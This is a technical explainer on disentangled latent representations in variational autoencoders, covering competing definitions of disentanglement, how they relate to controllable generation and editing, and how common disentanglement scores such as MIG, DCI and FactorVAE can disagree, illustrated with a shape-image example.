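# Disentangled latent concepts in variational autoencoders and controllable generation

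## Variational autoencoders and what it means to control them

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks, an encoder that learns to compress data, such as images, into short lists of numbers called codes, and a decoder that learns to rebuild the data from those codes. After training, a user can feed random codes to the decoder to generate new images that resemble the training images. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the method.

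Users might be able to control what a variational autoencoder generates through its code. Each coordinate of the code is a latent axis, called "latent" because the data never show it directly. If one axis held only size and another held colour, a user could set the size of a generated object by changing one number. Factors of variation are the properties that helped to produce the data points and that differ between them. A concept is a factor that people recognise and name. A representation is disentangled when each concept has its own latent axis, though the exact definitions differ.

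Our running example is a VAE that learns from pictures of a single shape on a plain background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it varies in size from small to large and in colour from red to blue. Researchers test disentanglement on datasets much like this one. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 images of white squares, ellipses and hearts at six scales, 40 orientations, and 32 positions in each direction. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 images generated from six factors, including the object's colour, scale and shape. Unlike most collections of real photographs, both datasets contain every combination of factor values exactly once, so an object's shape can't be predicted from its size.

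### From picture to code and back

Given a picture, the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent axis: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (or equivalently a variance). Together they describe a small cloud of plausible codes. The model draws one code from the cloud by computing, on each axis,

z = μ + σε,

where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The decoder then turns z into a picture. For a large red heart, the encoder might output μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 on an axis that tracks size, so that the drawn values mostly fall between 1.3 and 1.7. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw in this form, which they call the reparameterization trick, so that all the randomness sits in ε. Training can then calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result, and adjust the encoder to suit.

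An ordinary autoencoder assigns each picture a single point, with no random draw. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that these points can settle into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and that a point from an empty region decodes to something meaningless. In a VAE, the decoder has to rebuild the picture from any code in its cloud, which encourages neighbouring codes to give similar pictures. Training also penalises clouds that stray from a common distribution, which discourages large gaps between them.

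### The training objective

That common distribution is the prior, from which the finished model will draw its codes. It usually consists of independent standard normals, one per axis. Under the model, the probability of a picture x is the average of p(x | z), the probability that the decoder gives to x from the code z, over all the codes that the prior might supply. With a neural network as decoder, nobody can compute this average exactly. Kingma and Welling's method instead maximises a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

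log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to x, p(z) is the prior, and E is an average over codes drawn from q(z | x).

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when codes sampled from the encoder's distribution for a picture decode to something close to that picture. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the term equals the negative squared pixel error divided by twice that variance, plus a constant.

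The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. For normal clouds and a standard normal prior it has a simple formula, a sum over axes of

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

An axis with μ = 0 and σ = 1 incurs no penalty, and if every picture has those values, the axis carries no information. The size axis above, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, incurs a penalty of about 2.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Recording something precisely therefore adds a penalty, and is worthwhile only where reconstruction improves by more than that penalty. β-VAE, a variant common in work on disentanglement, multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually above 1.

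The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes that could have produced x under the current decoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that maximising the bound therefore improves the generative model and the encoder together. The ELBO has one term that favours good reconstructions and another that keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior. Neither term refers to size, shape or colour, so the codes may or may not follow the concepts that a person would pick out.

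The balance between the terms also determines which differences between images the code keeps, and therefore which factors a user can control. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization* (Kalinin, 2026) solves an idealised case with two equally common images, one latent axis and the best possible decoder. The images keep separate codes only if the squared pixel distance between them exceeds 4β times the assumed noise variance. Below that threshold, both images get the same cloud, and the decoder outputs their average. By this reasoning, a slight difference in size, which alters only the pixels along a shape's outline, should disappear before a strong difference in colour, which alters the whole interior.

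Above the threshold, the two images stay separate, but the decoder's output still changes smoothly from one to the other along the axis. Weakening the penalty narrows this transition but never removes it. This matters for a concept like shape because there is no natural halfway point between a square and a heart. A continuous axis from one to the other must still have a middle, where Kalinin's model produces a blend of the two.

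### Prior and aggregate posterior

To generate a new picture, a user draws each coordinate of a code from the prior and decodes the result. The decoder, however, practised on codes from the encoder. Their overall distribution is the aggregate posterior, the average of the clouds for all N pictures in the dataset:

q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z | xₙ)

A single picture's cloud of codes should not match the prior, because it would then carry no information about the picture. Generation only requires that the clouds together match the prior. *ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) splits the average KL penalty into two parts. One is the mutual information between pictures and codes, which measures how much a code reveals about which picture it came from. The other is the KL divergence of the aggregate posterior (the average of all the clouds) from the prior, which could in principle be close to zero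 without making the model worse.

Hoffman and Johnson fitted VAEs to MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The mismatch accounted for only 0.21 of the 7.41 nats of penalty with two latent axes, but 8.35 of 19.17 with ten and 9.53 of 20.2 with twenty. In the two larger models, the mutual information was also close to its ceiling of 11 nats, which means that the clouds hardly overlapped. These results suggest that two-dimensional latent spaces, which are easy to plot on a page, understate the mismatch in larger ones.

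A latent gap, often called a hole, is a region that is likely under the prior but holds few or no training codes. The decoder almost never receives codes from such a region during training, and Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, note that it typically turns them into outputs unlike the data. Researchers can see how much these gaps harm generated samples by changing the prior. Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, first trained an ordinary VAE and then fitted a more flexible prior to its aggregate posterior. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, fell from 48.73 to 38.96 on pictures of faces and from 108.6 to 77.17 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Since the second stage adjusts only the prior, the improvement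 probably comes from the change in where codes are sampled.

The effect can be far larger in models with many latent variables. In *Empirical Variational Autoencoder*, Shiohara (2026) trained a VAE that represents an image as a sequence of codes, with a prior that predicts each code from the ones before it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its FID was 7.68, against 100.27 for a model of almost the same size with the usual fixed prior. Shiohara links this weakness of conventional VAEs to their present role in large generative systems, where they more often compress data for another model than generate on their own.

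The aggregate posterior could itself serve as the prior, but evaluating it would require a pass over the whole dataset, as *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, and Bauer and Mnih warn that such a prior in effect memorises the training set. A learned prior can also make control harder. With independent normals, a user can fix the size axis and sample the others as usual. If the axes depend on one another under a learned prior, the other coordinates have to be sampled from their distribution given the chosen size, which is harder and may bring unwanted changes in shape or colour.

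A code that falls in a gap in the latent space may decode poorly, but it does not always. Kalinin, mapping a two-dimensional VAE of handwritten digits, points out that a code can be probable under the prior, lie where data are sparse, and still decode to an image that an independent classifier labels with confidence. The only way to know the output is to decode the code and measure the result.

### Three requests that go by the name of control

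Suppose a user wants a hundred new pictures of large shapes, with shape and colour left to chance. The natural method is to fix the size axis at 1.5, sample the other axes from the prior, and decode. The encoder is not needed, except perhaps beforehand to find which value corresponds to "large". The request succeeds if all hundred shapes are large and if squares, ellipses, hearts and the different colours still appear as often as they should. It fails if another axis also affects size, or if many of the hundred codes fall in gaps in the latent space.

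Editing, unlike generation from scratch, starts with a picture the user already has, say a small blue ellipse that the user wants to make larger. The encoder converts the picture into a code, the user replaces the size coordinate, and the decoder draws the result. Changing the coordinate step by step while holding the others fixed, and decoding at each step, is called a traversal. If the code does not record the exact shade of blue, the shade may change even when the user leaves the size alone. But because the other coordinates come from a real picture, the edited code will often be closer than a random draw to the codes the decoder was trained on. *Controllable Data Generation by Deep Learning* (2022), a review of the field, likewise divides methods into generation from scratch and transformation of source data.

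The third request can arise on either route. A user might ask for a large red heart when the training set contained large shapes, red shapes and hearts, but never all three together. If size, colour and shape each have an axis, the user can write down the code, because every coordinate has a familiar value. But the combination is new, so the code almost inevitably lies in a latent gap, where the decoder has not been trained directly. The decoder may apply "large", "red" and "heart" separately, as a person would, or it may have learned particular combinations and produce something else. dSprites and 3D Shapes contain all combinations, so experimenters have to withhold some to test this.

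A model can succeed at one request and fail at another. A model with an accurate encoder and a badly matched prior could edit existing pictures well but produce poor random samples. A model that edits and samples well could still fail on the request for a large red heart.

### Controllability and disentanglement

In *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, a study of VAEs that generate short melodies, Pati and Lerch (2021) define controllability as a model's capacity to change chosen attributes of its output "selectively, independently, and predictably". For the shape-drawing model, control is selective if the user can choose size as the attribute to change. It is independent if shape and colour stay the same when the size changes, and predictable if the user knows in advance what a setting will do, for instance that a higher value always gives a larger shape. Control can be independent without being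 predictable. An axis might leave shape and colour unchanged but run from small to large to medium along its length, which would make it nearly useless for controlling size.

The definition concerns the decoder's output, whereas common measures of disentanglement evaluate the codes that the encoder assigns to existing data. A good disentanglement score therefore doesn't establish control without a further argument or experiment. Pati and Lerch found that methods with similar disentanglement scores differed considerably in the control they gave, and they attribute much of the difference to the decoder and to holes in latent space. Kalinin also cautions that latent structure can line up with the axes without separating the physical factors behind the data.

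Is a disentangled axis necessary? Size might increase along a diagonal between two latent axes, and a user who knew that direction could move along both axes at once. A designer with labelled data could also give the decoder the desired size as an extra input, so size would not need its own latent axis. Either method might give selective, independent and predictable control over size without the one-concept-per-axis code that disentanglement requires. The answers to both questions may differ between sampling, editing and generating combinations absent from training.

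## Definitions of disentanglement and the control each one implies

The phrase "each concept has its own latent axis" can mean that moving one axis changes one concept, that changing one concept moves one axis, or that a given value on an axis always produces the same size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) noted that no formal definition was widely accepted, and Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, report that this is still true. The choice of definition matters to users because a model can meet one definition and fail another, and the definitions support different kinds of control.

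### One axis per factor

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave an early and much-cited statement of the informal idea in *Representation Learning*. They wanted representations that separate the explanatory factors behind the data, such as the light sources, object shapes and surface materials in an image. They contrasted this with invariance, where a network learns to ignore whatever its task doesn't need. Since it is hard to know in advance which factors later tasks will need, they recommended separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. Keeping this information also helps with control, because a user can't adjust a property that the code has dropped.

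Later papers related disentanglement to single axes, but in opposite directions. Almudévar and Ortega describe one group of papers in which a change on one axis corresponds to a change in one factor, and another in which a change in one factor leads to a change on one axis. Only the first definition describes what a user of the shape-drawing model's decoder does, which is to move an axis and change the picture. The second describes how the code changes when a large heart replaces a small one in the input.

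A code is modular if each axis captures at most one factor, and compact if only one axis captures each factor. If two axes both affect size and nothing else, the code is modular but not compact. Fixing one axis still lets size vary with the other, so a user who wants large shapes has to find both.

Even modularity is hard to define when factors depend on one another. In a collection of fruit pictures, a perfect shape axis still reveals something about colour, because bananas are usually yellow. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require only that the shape axis give no further information about the other factors once the shape is known. This fixes the definition, but a user still has to decide how choosing "banana" should affect the colour. A user sampling typical fruit would want mostly yellow bananas, but one turning a red strawberry into a banana may want to keep it red.

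### Transformations that split into parts

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations of the world instead of a list of factors. Their example is a grid that holds one object, which can move or change hue. Suppose the grid has four columns, four rows and four hues, which gives 64 possible states. Columns, rows and hues all wrap around, so an object that steps right from the last column reappears in the first.

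These transformations form a group, which means roughly that any two of them combine into another and that each can be undone. Every one amounts to three separate numbers: steps right, steps up and steps around the hue circle. The group therefore splits into three parts,

G = G_x × G_y × G_c,

each of which changes one property and leaves the other two alone.

A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if the latent space divides into matching parts, and each kind of transformation affects only its own part. The map from the world to the code must also respect the transformations:

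f(g · w) = g · f(w)

Here w is a state of the world, g is a transformation such as moving an object, and f renders the state as an image and then encodes the image. Moving the object and then applying f must give the same code as applying f first and then changing the code correspondingly.

The parts can have several dimensions, and they don't have to follow the latent axes. In one of Higgins and colleagues' constructions, each column of the grid becomes a point on a circle, and a step to the right rotates that point, by 90 degrees if the grid has four columns. The point needs two coordinates, and traversing either one alone would leave the circle and reach a code that no picture has. The user can still control horizontal position separately, but by rotating the point in two dimensions rather than moving a single slider.

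Some properties that look separate can't have separate controls under this definition. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed, so three-dimensional rotations don't split into three independent parts. Orientation can have only a single control, though that control can still be separate from colour. Size also fits the definition awkwardly, because a transformation in a group has to apply to every state, and a shape that already fills the picture can't grow.

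A group can also split in more than one way, and Higgins and colleagues warn that some splits mix colour with position. In the small grid, for example, one move could be "one step right and one step around the hue circle" and the other a plain change of hue. These two moves generate every combination of horizontal and hue changes, and they split that group just as cleanly as separate horizontal and hue moves do. A representation based on this split would store the column in one part and the difference between hue and column in the other. It would count as disentangled, yet a user who changed only the first part would move the object and recolour it at the same time. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and leave the problem of finding it to later work.

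Their definition concerns the mapping from the world to the latent code and does not mention a decoder. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) likewise defines the linear version as a property of the encoding map. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) connects a similar idea more closely to generation. It defines two transformations as disentangled from each other when they modify different components of the latent representation.

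### Recovering the true factors

A stricter definition compares the code with the factors that really produced the data. Let s be the list of true factors, g* the process that turns them into a picture, and e the encoder. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write the relation between factors and code as

e(g*(s)) = h(s)

and classify encoders by the kind of function h that connects the two.

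In the strongest case, h only reorders the factors and rescales each one. For example, the first axis might hold −0.5 times the colour and the second twice the size. If the decoder inverts the encoder, a user who learns the order, signs and scales once can then calculate any setting. A size of 1.5 corresponds to a value of 3 on the second axis.

A looser version lets each axis hold any smooth, invertible function of its own factor. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) expresses this as a graph that links each true factor to the axes that depend on it. The representation is disentangled if every factor links to exactly one axis and every axis to exactly one factor. For example, an axis might hold the cube of the size. Moving the axis from 0 to 1 then raises the size by one unit, but raising it by another unit means moving the axis from 1 to 8. Equal steps along the axis change the size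 by different amounts, so the user needs a calibration curve. The sizes still stay in order along the axis, because a smooth invertible function of one variable can only rise or only fall, so an axis cannot run from small to large to medium.

Joshi and colleagues also describe recovery up to an affine map, where each axis may hold a weighted sum of all the factors. This code keeps all the information about size and colour, since both can be solved for if the weights are known. But changing a single axis may change both at once instead of controlling either one separately.

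Recovery also depends on what counts as a factor. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. All four are measurable, but the resistance depends on the temperature, and the voltage equals the current times the resistance, so only two can vary freely. No representation could let a user change the voltage while keeping the other three fixed. Shape in the running example raises a different problem, because no smooth invertible function can map its three separate values onto a continuous axis.

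### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition closest to what a user does. It splits disentanglement into two properties of the generator, which in a VAE is the decoder. Its illustration uses generated objects that vary in size, shape and colour, much like those in the running example.

Consistency means that fixing an axis fixes its concept. To check it for a size axis z₁, draw a value for z₁ once, draw the remaining axes twice, decode both codes and compare the sizes:

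E ‖e*_size(g(z₁, z_rest)) − e*_size(g(z₁, z′_rest))‖² = 0

Here g is the decoder, z_rest and z′_rest are the two draws of the other axes, and e* is an ideal function that recovers the true factors from an image. E averages over codes drawn from the prior.

Restrictiveness means that changing an axis changes only its concept. The check keeps the other axes still, draws z₁ twice, and compares everything except size:

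E ‖e*_rest(g(z₁, z_rest)) − e*_rest(g(z₁′, z_rest))‖² = 0

Shu and colleagues say an axis disentangles size if it satisfies both the consistency and restrictiveness formulas. Either formula alone has trivial solutions. A decoder that draws every shape at medium size satisfies consistency, and an axis that the decoder ignores satisfies restrictiveness. They exclude these cases by also requiring the generated data to match the real data.

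Sampling with an axis fixed requires consistency but not restrictiveness. Generating a hundred large shapes means repeating the procedure in the first formula with z₁ held at 1.5. If the axis is consistent, all hundred shapes have the same size. If the generated data also match the real data overall, and each size corresponds to a single value of z₁, then fixing the axis amounts to selecting pictures of that size from the data, so colours and shapes appear in the same proportions as in real pictures of that size.

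Editing requires restrictiveness. When the user enlarges the small blue ellipse, it has to remain a blue ellipse. Consistency matters here only if the user also wants a given setting to produce the same size in every picture. Otherwise the user can move along the axis, look at the result and adjust.

A decoder that reverses the size axis for some shapes shows that neither property implies the other. In this example, size, measured from the average, equals z₁ for hearts and −z₁ for squares and ellipses, while colour and shape each have their own axis. Because z₁ is distributed symmetrically about zero, each shape still appears in the right mix of sizes, and the generated data have exactly the right distribution. The size axis is restrictive, since moving it never alters colour or shape, but it is not consistent, because z₁ = 2 gives large hearts and small squares. The shape axis is consistent,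 since fixing it fixes the shape, but it is not restrictive, because moving it from heart to square can also turn a large heart into a small square.

Shu and colleagues found both faults in trained models. In one model trained on 3D Shapes, each setting of an axis always gave the same object colour regardless of the other axes, but moving the axis also changed the type of object. In another, moving an axis changed only the object's colour, but the resulting colour also depended on the other axes. Such cases may be uncommon, since scores for the two properties were strongly correlated across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on the same dataset, using labels or paired examples that targeted one factor at a time. Their theory doesn't require this correlation, and they left the reason for it as an open question.

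Consistency and restrictiveness constrain each other across axes. If the size axis is consistent, no other axis affects size, so changing the other axes can alter only colour and shape. A user who needs only a size control can therefore accept a model that mixes colour and shape on its remaining axes. If every axis is consistent, every axis is also restrictive, and the model supports both sampling and editing for all its concepts.

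If consistency held exactly on every axis, the code for a large red heart would decode correctly even though that combination was absent from training. However, trained models only approximate the formulas. Because the formulas average over the prior, a model can decode a rare combination badly while the average error stays close to zero.

Neither formula guarantees the predictability in Pati and Lerch's definition of control, because neither ensures a steady increase along the axis, as Shu and colleagues point out.

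### A model with rotated axes

A simple calculation shows how far an axis can be from consistent in a model that fits its data perfectly. Leave shape aside, and let size s and colour c be independent standard normals, with higher values of c for bluer shapes. The model's axes are rotated by 45 degrees relative to these factors:

z₁ = (s + c)/√2  and  z₂ = (c − s)/√2

The decoder reverses the rotation, so it draws a shape with

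s = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  c = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

If z₁ and z₂ come from the usual prior, s and c each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Size and colour are therefore again independent standard normals, as in the data.

If we now fix z₁ at 2 and sample z₂, the size becomes 1.41 − 0.71z₂, which has mean 1.41 and variance 0.5. About 95% of the shapes have sizes between 0.03 and 2.80, so the batch runs from average to very large. Setting z₁ to 2 fixes the sum of size and colour at 2.83, so the largest shapes in the batch are also the reddest.

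By the consistency formula, fixing z₁ removes only half of the variation in size. Two samples with the same z₁ differ in size by 0.71 times the difference between their z₂ values. The z₂ difference has a mean square of 2, so the mean squared difference in size is 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0 for a consistent axis and 2 for two unrelated draws from the model. Raising z₁ by 1 with z₂ fixed increases both size and colour by 0.71, so an edit meant to enlarge a shape also makes it bluer.

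With a rotation of only 10 degrees, the mean squared difference would be 0.06. The sizes at a setting of 2 would have mean 1.97 and standard deviation 0.17, which many users would accept.

The 45-degree model is disentangled under some definitions but not others. It fails the informal definition because each axis carries two factors. It recovers the true factors up to an affine map, but not up to reordering and rescaling. It satisfies the symmetry-based definition if the relevant transformations are shifts in size and shifts in colour, because each kind of shift moves the code along its own diagonal. Higgins and colleagues don't require these diagonals to line up with the axes. For control, calling the model disentangled is reasonable only if the user knows where the diagonals lie. Such a user can get shapes of size 2 by sampling any code for which z₁ − z₂ = 2.83.

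### Disentangled encoders with entangled decoders

In the rotated model, the encoder and decoder fail together because each exactly reverses the other, but in a trained VAE one can fail without the other. Shu and colleagues also define consistency for the encoder, which requires its value on the size axis to stay the same when the colour and shape vary but the true size is fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the decoder takes the size from that axis alone.

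An encoder can separate two factors even when the decoder mixes them. Suppose that every large shape in the training data is blue and every small one is red, so that size and colour always have equal values. The encoder puts size on z₁ and colour on z₂, and does so correctly even for a large red shape, which it has never seen. The decoder might still set the size to the average of z₁ and z₂. These are equal for every training picture, so reconstruction is perfect and training does not correct the decoder. If a user then sets z₁ to 2 and samples z₂ from a standard normal prior, the generated sizes have mean 1 and variance 0.25.

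A VAE often has more axes than the data have factors, and the spare axes can cause the same trouble. Joshi and colleagues extend the recovery definition to this case by looking for a subset of axes that holds the factors and ignoring the rest. Ignoring the spare axes is harmless when only reading the latent code, but sampling fills them with random values, which may change the decoder's output.

Encoder properties would carry over to the decoder if the encoder could recover the original code from any picture the decoder generates. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that ordinary training doesn't ensure this. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted. They explain that training uses a finite set of pictures and doesn't constrain how the encoder handles others. They therefore also train the encoder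 on generated pictures, which should make its codes a better guide to what the decoder does.

Almudévar and Ortega define disentanglement by how the encoder produces codes from data. They suggest that if one variable in the code is enough to predict a factor, manipulating that variable would be enough to control the factor in generated output. This requires a further assumption about the decoder, as the example with tied size and colour shows. Galperin and Köthe (2024), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, object to encoder-based measures on similar grounds and define their own measures on the decoder.

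Encoder checks remain common partly because they are easier to run. On a synthetic dataset, a researcher can compare the codes of pictures that share a size. A decoder check needs a way to measure the size of each generated shape. This is simple for a heart on a plain background, but an attribute such as hairstyle is much harder to measure. Shu and colleagues state their main definitions for the generator, but they used encoders for all the measurements in their experiments, including the correlation across 864 models.

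## Scores for disentanglement and what they miss

Researchers first judged disentanglement by looking at traversals. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) objects that a fair comparison between methods would mean inspecting traversals for many pictures and many training runs, which takes too long and is too subjective. Numerical scores avoid both problems, but they measure the encoder instead of the decoder's output. The eight scores described here all start from pictures whose size, shape and colour are already known. The tester encodes the pictures and compares the codes with the known values, but never changes a latent value and decodes the result.

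The scores require the known values of the factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) explain in *β-VAE* that checking whether the axes are independent would not be enough, because older methods such as principal component analysis produce uncorrelated axes that generally don't line up with the factors. Similarly, the model with axes rotated by 45 degrees has two independent axes, but each mixes size with colour.

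### Scores that fix or change a true factor

Three of the scores require a simulator, or a dataset complete enough to replace one, because the tester has to set a factor's value and get new pictures with that value. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes this as intervening on the factors. This intervention changes the picture that goes into the encoder, whereas a user intervenes on a latent axis.

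For the β-VAE score, the tester picks a factor, say size, and renders two pictures with the same size but random shapes and colours. The encoder gives each picture a mean code, and the tester takes the absolute difference between the two codes on every axis. An axis that holds only size will show a difference near zero. The tester averages the differences over many such pairs and labels the resulting list "size". After collecting lists for all the factors, the tester trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from a list, and the classifier's accuracy is the score.

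A model can get a perfect score on this test without representing one of the factors. *Disentangling by Factorising* shows a β-VAE trained on dSprites that has axes for horizontal position, vertical position and scale but none for orientation. It still scores 100% when shape is left out of the test, because the classifier identifies orientation by elimination. If none of the three axes has a small difference, the pairs must have shared an orientation.

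The same paper introduced the FactorVAE score to close this loophole. The tester again fixes one factor, but now encodes a whole batch of pictures, divides each axis by its standard deviation over the dataset, and notes which axis varies least within the batch. Each batch counts as one vote that pairs an axis with a factor. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200 pictures and matches each axis with the factor it most often goes with across 800 batches. The score is the share of another 800 batches for which this rule predicts the right factor. The classifier receives only the index of the least variable axis, so it can no longer identify a factor by elimination. The two scores correlated only loosely (0.40) in a check on trained models in *Disentangling by Factorising*.

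However, the FactorVAE score registers which axis varies least and takes no account of how much it still varies. Suppose we rotate the axes of the size-and-colour model by 30 degrees instead of 45:

z₁ = 0.87s + 0.5c  and  z₂ = 0.87c − 0.5s

When the tester fixes size, z₁ has variance 0.25 and z₂ has variance 0.75, so every vote pairs z₁ with size. When the tester fixes colour, every vote pairs z₂ with colour. The FactorVAE and β-VAE scores are therefore both 100%. Yet with z₁ fixed and z₂ sampled, a quarter of the variance in size remains, and raising z₁ by 1 changes colour by 0.5 as well as size by 0.87. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, say the FactorVAE score detects whether factors line up with axes. It detects a rotation of exactly 45 degrees, where the two variances tie, but misses any smaller rotation.

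The interventional robustness score measures how much the value on a latent axis changes when the concept it encodes stays fixed. To test a size axis, for example, the tester holds size fixed, changes the colour and shape in the simulator, and records how much the code on that axis deviates. A small deviation means the axis is robust. This score is close to Shu and colleagues' consistency for the encoder and, like that measure, it doesn't guarantee consistency in the decoder.

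All three tests assume that the tester can combine factor values freely. *Disentangling by Factorising* notes that if the data lack some combinations, it may be impossible to hold one factor fixed while the rest vary, and that its own score is unsuitable for factors that depend on one another.

### Scores that compare codes with labels

The other five scores require only a sample of pictures labeled with the true value of each factor, not a simulator. Each score is based on a table with a row for every axis and a column for every factor, whose entries measure how strongly each axis is related to each factor. The scores differ in how they measure this relation and in whether they are calculated by row or by column.

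Chen and colleagues' mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the value on an axis reveals about a factor. For each factor it takes the two axes that share the most information with it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the most information that any axis could share with it:

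MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of known factors, vₖ is one of them, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are its best and second-best axes. A factor with two equally common values, such as "small" and "large", has an entropy of one bit. If it shares 0.8 bits with its best axis and 0.3 bits with its second-best, its gap is (0.8 − 0.3)/1 = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues' own estimate uses the encoder's full distributions over the whole dataset. A common shortcut uses only the means of those distributions. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) takes 10,000 samples, sorts the values on each axis into 20 bins, and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value.

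The subtraction lowers the score when rotated axes each hold part of a factor, or when a second axis repeats what the first already holds. It doesn't lower the score when an axis also holds other factors. Suppose size and colour have two values each, and a single axis has four separate positions for small red, small blue, large red and large blue. Size and colour each share one bit with this axis and none with the others. Both gaps equal 1, the best possible score, although a user can't set size on this axis without also setting colour.

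Modularity covers that case because it is calculated from the same kind of table, but by rows. For each axis, the tester finds the factor with which it shares the most information, then lowers the axis's score for any information it shares with other factors. The four-position axis would score low. Modularity has the opposite weakness, since it does not penalize two axes that both hold only size.

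Separated attribute predictability (SAP), like MIG, measures the gap between the best two axes, but it uses linear regression instead of mutual information. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) describes the calculation for continuous factors. The tester fits a regression for each pair of a factor and an axis and records R², the share of variance explained. For each factor, the tester subtracts the second-highest R² from the highest, then averages these differences across factors to get the score.

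Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three numbers where others had one: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI. The tester trains one regression model per factor to predict it from the whole code, and then reads off how important each axis was to each prediction. For disentanglement, the importances in an axis's row become shares that add up to 1, and the axis scores

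D = 1 − H,

where H is the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base K, the number of factors. An axis with shares of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for colour has

H = 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469,

so its disentanglement is about 0.53. The overall score averages the axes, giving more weight to those that matter more for the predictions. Completeness is the same calculation on columns, and is high when one axis does most of the work of predicting each factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

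The score depends on how many factors the dataset has. In the example, 0.53 seems low for an axis that is nine-tenths about size. If the dataset had ten factors, and the other eight had no importance for this axis, the logarithms would be to base ten and the same axis would score 0.86. The regression method also affects the score. Eastwood and Williams tested models on pictures of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. With linear regression, an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, which average many decision trees, the VAE scored 0.86 and the β-VAE 0.90, so their order changed.

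The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different axis so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations. The usual version uses Pearson correlation, which is highest for a straight-line relation. The Spearman version compares ranks, so any relation that always rises or always falls gets the maximum score.

The 30-degree model shows how far these scores can disagree about a single encoder:

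| Score | Value for the 30-degree model |
|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.87 |
| SAP | 0.50 |
| DCI disentanglement (linear regression) | 0.05 |

The DCI value is so low because the regression weights for size and colour on each axis are 0.87 and 0.5, which give shares of 0.63 and 0.37, fairly close to an even split. A reader who saw only one of the scores could conclude that the model was perfectly disentangled or hardly disentangled at all, depending on which score it was. Fixing z₁ removes three quarters of the variance in size, which is useful for rough control but inadequate for precise control.

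### When factors depend on one another

This kind of disagreement would matter less if each score were always higher for better encoders. Joshi and colleagues tested this without training any networks. They drew values for the true factors, converted them to codes with a formula they chose, and scored the codes, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. Because they had built each encoder, they knew what value a sound score should have, and any error came from the score rather than from training. They concentrated on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², here the share of variance in the factors that a regression on the whole code can explain. MCC and R² are the most common scores in research on recovering true factors. Of the 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 that they reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. Every score they tested failed in at least one setting.

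One setting is correlation between the factors. Joshi and colleagues kept an encoder fixed, with every axis a mixture of factors, and made the factors more and more alike. MCC climbed as high as 0.97, although the encoder was as mixed as before. Their formula for a symmetrical mixture makes the reason plain. Let the axes be

z₁ = s + ½c  and  z₂ = c + ½s,

and let ρ be the correlation between size and colour, both with variance 1. The MCC is then

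(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ),

which is 0.89 when size and colour are unrelated and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. If large shapes are nearly always blue, a mixture of size and blueness is hard to tell from size alone. For control, nothing has improved. A decoder that reverses the formula makes a shape larger by 1.33 and redder by 0.67 whenever a user raises z₁ by 1, whatever the value of ρ.

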